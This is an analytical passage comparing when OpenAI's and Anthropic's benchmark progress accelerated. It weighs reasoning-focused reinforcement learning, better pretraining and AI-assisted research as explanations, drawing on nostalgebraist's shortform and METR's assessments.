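Looking at companies separately removes some of this ambiguity. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist does so in a note in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models began improving faster and overtook the others to become the frontier. Anthropic's progress showed no break that year but sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

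The public scores are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Fable 5 in June 2026. Much of that speedup depends on Fable 5, since the later pace is only 16 points a year if we stop at Claude Opus 4.8, less than two weeks earlier.

The breaks came at different dates for different companies, which is better evidence for a cause inside each company than a single industry-wide break would be. New chips, better public datasets or easier benchmarks would have affected both companies at about the same time. But Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, and its public score rose by 7.5 points at equal loss. nostalgebraist's explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic did not scale up reasoning training until some months later, which is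 plausible but hard to confirm from outside.

The acceleration has at least two other possible explanations, and one is better pretraining. Fable 5's base model has a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for the Sonnets of 2024 and early 2025, so better text prediction probably accounts for some of the acceleration. The other is that AI now speeds up Anthropic's research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR considers AI the probable driver of much of the gain but found no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

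Outsiders can't properly assess this explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. nostalgebraist objects that nobody attributed OpenAI's break in 2024 to AI assistance, because coding agents were not yet good enough, and sees no reason why a similar break a year later should need a different cause. The explanations also overlap, since AI assistants could speed up Anthropic's work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

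If the speedup came from adopting large-scale reasoning training, which a company can do only once, the company's pace should change once and then hold steady or decline. If it came from AI help, progress should keep accelerating, because that help should grow as the models improve. On Anthropic's own index, the average gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 was about 23 points a year. Released models then gained 7.5 points in about three months, from Fable 5 in June to Opus 5.5 in September, which is about 30 a year. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points from August to November, or about 42 a year. These rates are only weak evidence of further acceleration, because the earlier average includes the slower months before the break and three months is too short to establish a trend.
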